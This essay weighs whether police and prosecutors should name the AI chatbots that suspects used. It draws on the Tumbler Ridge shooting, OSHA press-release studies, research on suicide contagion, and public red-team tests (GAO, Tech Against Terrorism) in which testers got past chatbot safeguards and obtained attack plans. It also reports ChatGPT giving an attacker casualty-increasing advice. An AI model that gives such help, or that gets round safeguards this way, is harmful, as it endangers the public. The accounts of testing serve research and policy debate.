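A company that hasn't been charged gets no hearing in which to call witnesses or cross-examine the detective who described its product. OpenAI can get its reply into the newspapers within hours, but a small toymaker or app developer may struggle to. Naming products might also make companies less willing to help police. Waters said OpenAI found an account it believed belonged to the Florida State suspect and gave the information to police unprompted. A company that expected its help to lead to a hostile press conference might wait for a warrant.

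San Francisco has already withheld the names of AI products to avoid advertising them. In August 2024 the city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. His office blacked out the sites' names in the public copy of the complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). SFist (2024) reported that the office wanted to avoid sending the sites more traffic, and that they had drawn more than 200 million views in six months. The office invited victims to contact it by phone or online, so a victim who couldn't tell whether the complaint covered the site that had harmed her could ask.

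Chiu's office withheld only some information. Its complaint identified several of the companies allegedly responsible, and a deputy city attorney, Karun Tilak, mentioned Stable Diffusion at the press conference. The fear that naming a product will advertise it makes most sense for an obscure service whose selling point is its illegal use, and little sense for ChatGPT, which is already well known. But even when a famous product is named, a would-be attacker could learn that it had been useful to someone else.

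Withholding the product's name may also protect an investigation. If a suspect has accomplices, they could learn from the name which accounts police are reading, and delete their own. The Montreal investigation was still open when police announced the arrest, and they said that charges might follow. This is a good reason to delay naming the product, but not to withhold the name permanently, because it no longer applies once investigators have secured the records or closed the case.

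### Conditional naming

Supporters of conditional naming can accept much of both arguments. They can agree with supporters of naming that the public should hear about a companion app that urged a lonely user towards violence, and with critics that naming ChatGPT adds almost nothing when a suspect used it to look up a fireworks shop's opening hours. If each side is right about some cases, a fixed default will be wrong in others. Supporters of conditional naming therefore argue that officials should decide case by case, considering what the product did, how sure they are and what harm naming it could cause. They also want officials to set these criteria in advance, because a sheriff would struggle to devise them at a press conference after an explosion.

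San Francisco's lawsuit shows that officials can separate the decisions in this way. Chiu's office hid the websites' names but identified companies behind them and mentioned an underlying model. Under a conditional rule, officials would make such distinctions deliberately and explain them.

The advantage over case-by-case judgment is that other people could check the result. A named company could argue that its case failed a test, and a reporter could ask which test had kept another company's name out of a press release. Notifying the company could also catch mistakes, such as the wrong version or developer, before they spread. In the Anderegg case, Stability AI had to make its point about Runway ML to reporters after the announcement.

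How often officials named a product would depend largely on how strict the tests were. The AI Incident Database's editorial notes on the Palm Springs and Las Vegas bombings refer to a "but-for" standard of causation. In law, something is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. As a test for naming, this would exclude most cases in which a suspect only looked up facts, because he could have found them elsewhere. A test that asked only whether the suspect had used the product would allow naming in nearly every case. Officials could call either rule "conditional", but in practice the first would be close to withholding by default and the second close to naming as the norm.

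Conditional naming also needs a default. Evidence about a chatbot's role will often be incomplete, and sometimes the tests will give conflicting results. Whoever writes the rule has to decide in advance whether officials name the product in those cases. That returns them to the disagreement they hoped to avoid, though over fewer cases.

### What prosecutors asked for in December 2026

The letters that American prosecutors sent to AI companies on 3 December 2026 don't fit any of the three positions. The prosecutors asked for safeguards and, according to published accounts of the letters, took no view on when officials should name a product.

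The letters came from Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition led by Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, and Zach Klein, the city attorney of Columbus, Ohio. Twenty-one prosecutors signed them and sought meetings with ten companies and platforms, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Character.AI.

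The prosecutors called for five "commonsense safeguards", the Associated Press reported. They want chatbots to refuse help with illegally modifying guns, evading background checks or building untraceable weapons. If a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to switch to a crisis response that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations, and companies to refer serious threats to police or mental health teams. Finally, they want companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them. This last request is for openness about companies' own rules, so it doesn't cover what a district attorney should say about a suspect's phone.

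The prosecutors did name products in their examples. They cited the Florida boy who had talked to a Character.AI chatbot, a 23-year-old Texas man who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which the attacker killed eight people. All three cases had already received wide publicity, so repeating the names in a letter is weak evidence of how the prosecutors would handle a new case.

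The Tumbler Ridge example shows why some people want the product named as a starting point for further questions. OpenAI's human review of the attacker's banned account "did not identify credible and imminent planning", according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report. The company discovered only after the shooting that she had opened a second account. It has since told Canadian lawmakers that under its new rules it would have referred the banned account to police. Lawmakers could question OpenAI because they knew which company to ask.

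Someone who favours withholding the name could cite the same letters, since the prosecutors pressed ten companies at once without waiting for an attacker to use each company's product. On this view, officials can demand better safeguards without naming a company in every new case. Both readings are possible because demanding safeguards and naming a product are separate choices, so a prosecutor could sign such a letter and still write "an AI chatbot" in the next indictment.

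### Four points that divide the positions

The three positions differ on how naming the product affects developers and offenders, whether officials can identify it correctly, and whether naming it is fair.

Supporters of naming expect bad publicity to make developers spend more on safeguards. Critics expect it to lead to better public relations instead, or to discourage companies from keeping records and helping police. Evidence about how developers respond could strengthen or weaken the safety case for naming. It would not affect the open-justice argument, which holds that the public has a right to the facts of a criminal case, including the product's name, even if no developer changes anything.

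Naming a product might also lead imitators to a tool that worked, or show people looking for weak safeguards where to start. But an offender who learns that police recovered a suspect's ChatGPT conversations might avoid ChatGPT, and might then give up the plan or switch to an open-weight model. If naming mostly helps offenders, withholding the name is much easier to defend, at least for little-known products.

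The disagreement over accuracy is about both which product was involved and what role it played. Officials may know that a suspect opened ChatGPT without knowing which model he used, what answers he got or whether he acted on them. If officials usually get these details right within days, there is less reason to wait. The case for tests and prior notice is stronger if they often have to correct themselves, since the public may remember the first announcement and miss the correction.

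Even an accurate statement can be unfair to a company that faces no charge, and the positions differ on what such a company is owed. Critics of naming compare it to a person whom police mention in connection with a crime but never charge. Supporters compare it to a carmaker, which has no general right to keep its name out of a police report. Neither comparison is exact, because a company can't be jailed as a person can, and an AI product, unlike a car, can answer the user's questions before the crime.

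## Whether naming makes developers invest in safety

### Who bears the cost of an incident

If officials say that a criminal used "an AI chatbot", people may trust every chatbot a little less, including ones that would have refused to help him. Naming the product puts most of the distrust on the company that made it. Supporters of naming expect that company, and others that fear the same treatment, to spend more on safeguards.

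Suppose, for illustration, that news of a crime costs the AI industry $100 million in lost business. If nobody names the product and companies share the loss in proportion to their market share, a company with 20% of the market loses $20 million, even if the criminal used its product. If officials name its product, the company might lose $90 million and its competitors the other $10 million.

Suppose a new safeguard would cut the chance of such an incident by ten percentage points. It would be worth $2 million to a company that expects to stay anonymous and $9 million to one that expects officials to name it. If the safeguard costs $5 million, only the second company has a financial reason to buy it, although it would save the industry $10 million on average in either case. Naming the product in half of cases would still give the company a reason to buy the safeguard. Its expected loss from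 an incident would be $55 million, so the safeguard would be worth $5.5 million, slightly more than it costs.

The model assumes that customers can switch to a competitor, that the company knows roughly how well the safeguard works, and that officials identify the right product. It also assumes that the total loss stays the same, though a famous name could turn a local story into a national one and increase the loss.

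The model predicts that naming has the least effect on the developer of the most popular product, ChatGPT, which is also the product officials have named most often. A company with 60% of the market would lose $60 million even if officials didn't name it, so naming would raise its loss by only half. The effect on smaller developers could be larger than the model predicts. If people hear "AI chatbot" and think of ChatGPT, a small developer whose product helped a criminal may lose almost nothing until someone names it.

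In the original example, being identified costs the company an extra $70 million. It can avoid that loss by making its product safer, but also by making the product's role in a crime harder to discover.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

There are too few AI companies, and official statements about them are too recent, for a good statistical test of the model. The best evidence comes from American workplaces. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. It didn't tell the public about the cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff with the neighbours of those just below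 it. Workplaces on either side had broken the rules to much the same degree, so any later difference between their neighbours probably came from the publicity.

OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. In a longer draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) calculates that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. When a penalty was just above the cutoff, later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres still found 0.45 fewer violations on average. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% fall from an average of 2.36. Inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations also became about half as common near workplaces with penalties above the cutoff, though such accidents are rare and this result is less certain.

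In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft's figure was at least 40, which he called a likely underestimate because it left out workplaces further away.

Most of this evidence concerns companies that OSHA had not named. Violations also seemed to fall at the named workplaces, but the sample was small and Johnson calls the result only suggestive. He also cites a theory that a company with a ruined reputation may see little point in improving if it has few chances to show it has changed. If AI companies behave similarly, a sheriff who names ChatGPT might influence Google and Anthropic more than OpenAI.

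Johnson found that publicity had no effect on workplaces in other sectors at any distance. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, reports that nearby workplaces did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that a press release gives workers something to bargain with, which helps only if they have bargaining power. In a set of slides, Johnson (2022) also reports larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers. AI companies get plenty of coverage, so the harder condition for naming to meet is probably that someone who hears the product's name, such as a customer, an employee or a minister, is able to penalize the company for its failure.

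Unlike a police statement about a chatbot, an OSHA press release announced violations that the agency's own inspectors had found, along with the penalty. A police chief who names ChatGPT is usually describing what a customer did, and OpenAI may have broken no rule. OSHA's releases also described specific faults, such as missing guardrails, while a competitor can't learn from the name "ChatGPT" which safeguard failed. The missing detail may matter less than it seems, because nearby workplaces improved at least as much on rules the releases hadn't mentioned. But those workplaces already had hundreds of written safety standards to consult.

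Restaurant hygiene grades are a weaker precedent. Johnson cites research in which businesses improved after the public learned about their quality, including a 2003 study of hygiene grades by Jin and Leslie. Grades cover good restaurants as well as bad ones, so diners can compare them, but officials who name AI products mention only those that turn up in crimes. Hygiene grades therefore support publishing safety tests of every major model more than they support naming one chatbot after a bombing.

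### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most fully documented AI example is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. In June 2025 a local teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that she did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm, its threshold for contacting police. She later used a second account.

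On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself, DW reported. OpenAI had already arranged to meet provincial officials the following day. The province said OpenAI did not mention the account at that meeting and asked for a police contact a day later, according to Seek Your Sounds. It is unclear whether the employees at the meeting knew about the account.

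The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account from the press. After the Wall Street Journal reported on it, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them following the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The police had apparently known about the account without announcing it. The case is therefore evidence about publicity in general, and only indirectly about naming by officials.

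Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He said afterwards that they had presented "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported.

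On Thursday, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), replied to Solomon in writing that the company had already made its criteria for contacting police more flexible. Reviewers now recognized that a user might be dangerous without having typed out a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

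*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon went further in early March, asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked for its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

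Legal pressure on OpenAI grew over the summer, and by late September it faced 37 lawsuits from families affected by the shooting (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). British Columbia also sued. That month, Mother Jones published the contents of the attacker's chats, which showed her discussing mass murder with ChatGPT for months. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

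On 30 October OpenAI announced further changes under which ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI also said it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. It gave no earlier figure, as Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), so the number doesn't show how much its practice had changed. In December the American prosecutors who wrote to AI companies about gun violence complained that OpenAI still had no policy requiring it to alert police about users who planned to hurt others, the Associated Press reported.

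### Publicity, lawsuits or government pressure?

Government pressure best explains the new promises in the February letter. OpenAI offered ministers little on Tuesday, heard a threat of legislation, and sent a list of commitments on Thursday. O'Leary wrote that the company would set up the police contact point at the ministers' request. Publicity was still necessary, because news reports gave ministers a reason to summon OpenAI. The lawsuits came later and could have influenced the letter only if the company already expected them.

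But the most important change in the letter, the more flexible referral criteria, may have had none of these causes. O'Leary dated it to "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. If her date is right, OpenAI had made the change before the scandal brought it to public attention. Global News asked exactly when the company had made the changes and got no answer, so nobody outside the company can confirm or rule out this explanation.

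The causes of the October changes are even harder to separate. By then OpenAI faced the families' suits, the province's suit and a separate one from Florida, and the chats had been in the news for about five weeks.

The subject of each change offers some evidence that publicity influenced OpenAI. Until September the public knew that OpenAI had failed to call the police, but not what ChatGPT had said to the attacker. Ministers mostly asked about police referrals, and most of OpenAI's promises concerned detecting and reporting dangerous users. Then Mother Jones published the chats. According to Harrison Dupré, they showed ChatGPT giving the attacker specific advice on increasing the number of casualties. OpenAI's next changes restricted what ChatGPT would tell people about mass attacks.

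This order of events fits the idea that companies fix the failures outsiders can see, though it could be a coincidence, and OpenAI had probably been working on both problems throughout. If companies do respond this way, an official who says only that a suspect "used ChatGPT" may prompt OpenAI to act without giving it much reason to fix the right problem.

Tumbler Ridge offers little evidence of the effect Johnson found on companies that were not publicized themselves. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic reported two users to police within six weeks in late 2026. One had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive, which almost any company would report. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI's troubles influenced Anthropic unless we know how many users it reported before the shooting.

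### Logs, police and harmless requests

Critics of naming worry that companies will protect themselves by knowing less about users' chats. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge give some reason for this worry. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. But a company that had never reviewed the messages could not face such an allegation, and a company that deleted chat logs quickly would have less to hand over.

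However, deleting logs would not reliably keep a product's name secret, because police can also find conversations on a suspect's phone or computer. It would also leave the company without evidence that its product had refused to help or had urged the user to stop. OpenAI responded to the scandal by publicly promising more monitoring. These points don't fully answer the concern, because outsiders can't easily check whether a company has quietly shortened the time it keeps logs. A legal duty to keep certain records would address the problem more directly than withholding product names.

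The objection about cooperation has mixed support. OpenAI kept working with the police after the publicity. It gave the RCMP the second account, and in March 2026 it told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described a plan to kill his former girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had specified a target, a method and a deadline, so OpenAI might well have reported him under its old criteria.

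The company was much less forthcoming with authorities that could use its records against it. It refused to give the province the attacker's chats, Sharma said. In October it went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Eby also accused it of walking away from mediation with the families (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

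This pattern suggests that companies fear lawsuits and investigations more than being named in a police statement. The two are hard to separate, because potential plaintiffs learn whom to sue when officials name a product. Officials could soften the effect by crediting companies that cooperate. A police chief who says that a suspect used ChatGPT could add that OpenAI reported him, if it did, so that cooperating would help the company's reputation. Officials can still use warrants and court orders when a company won't help voluntarily.

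A company's caution may also make its product less helpful to ordinary users. OpenAI said its new limits on questions about past attacks would apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, and even to information available elsewhere online. A historian or a school-safety researcher will therefore get less help. The company is also working to withhold practical weapons information from users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

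Naming also risks pushing companies to report too many users to police. In the model, a company could lose $90 million if officials name it after it misses an attacker, but it loses almost nothing if police needlessly visit a novelist. OpenAI has said that unnecessary police involvement can distress users and their families. Canadian law professor Geist (2026), responding to the ministers' demands in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours more openness from AI companies over more reports to police.

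The reply is that companies also lose customers if their products refuse too much, and that a researcher can look up a past attack in a library or newspaper archive. This limits the harm from refusals but does little for someone the police have visited after a company's referral. Published figures would help such people more, especially if they showed how many referrals police considered justified. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. A total alone, like the one for the third quarter, could not show whether the company was reporting the right people.

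### Developers with little to lose

Some developers may not care if officials name them. People who download an open-weight model for free have no subscription to cancel, and the maker of an obscure app can close it and start again under another name. In both cases, the people who hear the bad news have little power over the developer, as in the workplaces with weak unions in Johnson's study.

The reply is only partly convincing for open-weight models. Some developers of these models also sell access to them or want large companies to build on them, and those customers may care about a scandal. Publicity could therefore influence a developer's next release, but not the copies people already have, such as the one on Anderegg's computer.

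Obscure apps are often easier to influence, because many depend on a larger company with a reputation to protect, as FoloToy's talking bear depended on OpenAI. An official who names both the app and the underlying model may pressure a company that can act, even if the app's maker is indifferent. But FoloToy found a replacement after OpenAI cut it off, so pressure on one supplier may lead an app's maker to switch to a less cautious one.

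## Whether naming helps imitators and people probing for weak safeguards

An official who names an obscure app may put little pressure on its maker while telling people who want a permissive chatbot where to find one. Critics of naming also worry that someone might imitate the crime, that someone already planning a crime might choose the named product to help with it, and that curious people with no crime in mind might start probing the product for ways round its safeguards.

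The risk also depends on what officials publish besides the name. A chat log, unlike the name alone, shows which questions the suspect asked, which wording got an answer and what the answer was, and a reader could copy all of it.

### Imitating the crime

No one seems to have studied imitation after officials named an AI product, so the closest evidence comes from research on mass killings and suicide. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted American data with a model in which each mass killing temporarily makes another more likely. They estimated that the extra risk after a mass killing with firearms lasts 13 days on average, and that each incident directly incites at least 0.30 new ones, or three for every ten.

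Other researchers dispute this. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues found that shootings increased news coverage but that the coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings.

The disagreement is partly about statistics. *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* describes simulations of eight years of killings, with and without contagion. The share of killings that fell within 14 days of the previous one differed by only 2% between the two models, so a researcher who only counted killings in that window could easily miss a real effect. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* reports a significant effect of media coverage, but its analysis covered only the most recent earlier shooting and only online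 reports. Contagion is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Even if Towers and colleagues are right about what happens after a killing, they did not measure whether it matters that reports name the attacker's tools. The public will hear about a hotel bombing whether or not the sheriff mentions a chatbot, so most of any copycat effect would happen anyway. Naming the product could add to the effect by drawing more attention to the story. "First attack planned with ChatGPT" is a more memorable headline than "man blows up rented truck", and it may reach people who would have ignored the second.

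The 13-day estimate might still help officials decide when to speak. In Las Vegas, the suspect was dead, so McMahill could have waited two weeks with little harm to the public. But a late announcement can put a crime back in the news and perhaps start a new period of risk, which weakens the case for waiting.

*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) distinguishes contagion, in which coverage incites people to attack, from imitation, in which attackers learn from earlier ones. A product's name is more relevant to imitation. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, the criminologist Ray Surette found that a minority of prisoners said they had attempted a crime they had seen depicted, and that they usually copied a technique. He concluded that copying is more common in property crime and other crimes with a practical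 goal, where the media can supply usable instructions, than in violence that expresses rage or grievance. If so, naming the tool used in a profitable fraud is riskier than naming the chatbot a school shooter used.

### Choosing a tool

Research on suicide offers better evidence about people who have already decided to act, because it can separate effects on how people act from effects on whether they act. In 1991 a bestselling book, *Final Exit*, recommended particular methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. *Increase in Suicide by Asphyxiation in New York City* (Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues, 1993) found a substantial increase in suicides by one of those methods in the year after publication. Suicides by other methods and the city's overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

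National figures show the same pattern. *Increase in fatal suicidal poisonings and suffocations* (1994) compares 1991 with 1990. Deaths by one of the book's methods rose from 334 to 437, or 30.8%, and deaths by the other rose from 3,143 to 3,314, or 5.4%. The total number of suicides did not change. This suggests that the book influenced people's choice of method more than their decision to die, although the study warns that such data cannot prove it. An extra hundred deaths would also be hard to detect in a national total many times larger.

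In Hong Kong, a new suicide method may have increased the total number of suicides, not just replaced other methods. In November 1998 local newspapers described in detail a woman's suicide by a method that the press had never reported before. By 2003 that method accounted for a quarter of the city's suicides, and the overall rate had risen from 12 to 18.6 per 100,000 people, according to *Suicide epidemics*. Property prices also collapsed in those years, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the new method.

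*Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) tried to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the economy. It analysed 6,958 suicides and 6,308 newspaper articles from September 1998 to the end of 2005, and adjusted for unemployment, divorce and property prices. On average, each article about the new method was followed by 0.56 additional suicides by that method, mostly within a day or two. Each article about a suicide by any other method was followed by an average of 0.50 additional suicides by other methods.

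These estimates are probably too high. Multiplying them by the number of articles would attribute about 3,300 deaths to newspaper reports, nearly half of all suicides in the period. But interviews also suggest that coverage influenced people's choice of method. *The Impact of Media Reporting*, a study of the same method's spread in Taiwan, cites research in which 87% of people who had survived an attempt said media reports had contributed to their choice of that method.

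If criminals choose chatbots in the same way, naming a product could attract some who would otherwise have used another one or none. Earlier researchers thought that news spreads a new method by bringing it to mind, but has little effect on methods everyone already knows. By that theory, naming an unknown app would be riskier than naming ChatGPT, which would be nearly harmless. The Hong Kong results don't fit the theory neatly, because Cheng and colleagues found an effect for familiar methods too. However, they grouped all the familiar methods together, so their result may reflect the effect of reading about any suicide, whatever the method.

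The comparison with suicide also exaggerates the danger of naming the product. A suicide method may be all the information a person needs, but someone who learns that a bomber used ChatGPT still has to get useful answers from it, then buy materials and build the device.

Guidelines for journalists reflect this difference between a fact and a recipe. After the actor Robin Williams killed himself in 2014, critics said that British journalists had breached reporting guidelines by sensationalising his death and detailing the method, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. Suicides rose by about 10% afterwards in the United States, Canada and Australia, despite successful efforts to improve coverage in the latter two, so careful wording doesn't remove the whole effect. Detail still seems to matter. The psychiatric researcher Madelyn Gould found that front-page stories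 and stories with considerable detail were more likely to be associated with clusters of teenage suicides, according to *Nationwide study finds US newspaper reporting of suicide linked with some teenage* (Medical Xpress, 2014).

The clearest lesson for officials is to keep prompts and replies out of press releases. The guidelines' reasoning would also apply to naming a drug's brand, since a reader could buy the drug and would then have most of the method. Naming a chatbot is more like naming the library where someone read about the drug, which would tell a reader little about the method.

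Naming might also deter offenders from using a product that keeps records, but they could get more help if they switched to an open-weight model. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, and 57% of all responses were full refusals. Two of them were open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Running a model like this takes more effort than opening an app, which will stop some people, but nobody knows how many.

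### How much a name reveals

Information theory offers a way to compare famous and obscure names. If a listener thought beforehand that a product had probability *p* of being the one the suspect used, hearing its name gives the listener log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A fair coin toss gives one bit, and each further bit halves the remaining possibilities.

A listener who knows only that the suspect used a chatbot can estimate the probability of each product from its share of all chatbot use. Naming a product with a 60% share then gives the listener log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.7 bits of information, which is less than the result of a fair coin toss. Naming one with a 0.5% share gives log₂(1/0.005), or about 7.6 bits, as much as learning which of 200 equally likely products the suspect used.

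Bits measure only how surprising a name is, so the name of an obscure chatbot that refuses every harmful request also carries 7.6 bits, even though it wouldn't help a criminal. The risk of advertising a product to criminals is largest when it is little known and has weak safeguards, like the websites for making fake nudes whose names San Francisco's city attorney blacked out.

The same calculation shows a weakness in a rule of naming only famous products. Suppose officials always name the leading products, which together have 90% of the market, and otherwise say "an AI chat application". Listeners who know the rule will realise that the phrase means one of the small products in the remaining 10%. That reveals log₂(10), or 3.3 of the 7.6 bits, but they would still have to find one product among the equivalent of 20. Officials could avoid this by sometimes withholding famous names too, for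 example when the product played only a trivial part in the crime.

Naming a version can reveal more than naming the product. If one in ten of a famous chatbot's users still has an older version with weaker safeguards, identifying that version adds 3.3 bits of information to the 0.7 from the product's name. Researchers need the version more than any other detail, but publishing it would also help people probing for weak safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw the weak version before officials announce it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so the risk of drawing people to it lasts as long as copies circulate.

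### What public tests have already revealed

Anyone looking for a chatbot that will help with an attack can already read about several tests of well-known products. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested chatbots in the spring of 2026 and released the results on 18 November. Meyer (2026) reported in USA Today that investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help (*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*).

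GAO did not compare the four products, though the headline could suggest that it had. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the results under the labels Platform A to Platform D. Two platforms produced information for a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO chose the four products from usage statistics and assigned both the scenarios and the letters at random.

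GAO reported that all four products gave usable help within 12 hours, but it left out the prompts and the "recipes". Kevin Walsh, who discussed the work for the agency, said this was for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The report also doesn't disclose which product received which scenario.

Using letters instead of product names in GAO's table protects the companies from an unfair ranking more than it protects the public from attackers. The testers tried only one scenario on each product, so even a table with names could not have shown that one was safer than another. A would-be attacker can still learn from GAO that the testers got past the safeguards of all four products, so he learns little more when a sheriff says that a suspect used ChatGPT.

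GAO's testers had to get around safeguards on every platform, including refusals and suspended accounts, to get such help. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. GAO said that the information was not new, but that the platforms had turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

Tech Against Terrorism went further than GAO and ranked the models it tested by name. In its July 2026 benchmark, Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. A person looking for a compliant model would learn more from that ranking than from a police statement about one suspect. The published results also show which change in wording made models more likely to comply, which is more useful than any name to someone probing for weak safeguards.

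In the benchmark's main result, around a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help that a web search would not easily find. Later accounts have changed what this figure measures. ICCT wrote that a third of the *models* gave helpful responses, which is a different claim because if every model gave such help a third of the time, a third of responses would be harmful but every model would have failed at least once.

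Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in his CTC Sentinel article *Guardrails Under Test* that 15 of 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine of them gave actionable and technically accurate content. Hadley's team graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 for each model. They asked each question once and did not press a model that refused, so he regards the figures as a minimum.

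A higher figure appeared in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed a larger test by the same organisation, which covered more than 130 models. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject after refusing hundreds of other requests. This doesn't conflict with the July figure, which is the share of responses rather than the share of models that failed a strict standard.

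In March 2026, the tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate also produced a public ranking that named the chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave help, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every exchange.

These publications weaken the argument for keeping a famous product's name secret, but they don't defeat it. A press conference after a bombing reaches many people who would never read a benchmark. A real attack may also persuade an imitator more than a test does, because it shows that someone in his position succeeded. Public tests mostly cover well-known products, so they give officials no reason to name an app that no tester has examined, since an offender would learn something new from the name.

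### Probing by the curious

When officials name a product, some people will test whether it would help them too. They may be journalists checking the story, researchers, teenagers daring one another, or hobbyists who collect ways around safeguards. Few of them intend to hurt anyone, but any who succeed can publish the result, and people who do intend harm can then use it.

The company behind a large hosted product can see much of this probing. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the four developers. By that company's account, about a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. The company could study those prompts afterwards and strengthen its safeguards. A burst of amateur probing after a press conference would give a company similar material, but it might also hide a few serious attackers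 among thousands of curious users.

The maker of a small app might not notice people probing it, or might welcome the traffic. The developer of an open-weight model will never see the probing that people do on their own computers. When an official names a product, the probing that follows is therefore most likely to improve safety at companies that already monitor their users, and most likely to cause lasting harm elsewhere.

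Attackers often exploit software flaws after someone publishes them, but naming an AI product gives them less help, because it shows only where to start looking and not what is broken. Organised groups don't need the name. ICCT describes research showing that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI, and that extremists share tips on defeating chatbots' safeguards. A sheriff's announcement is more likely to inform someone who is acting alone and has no network to ask.

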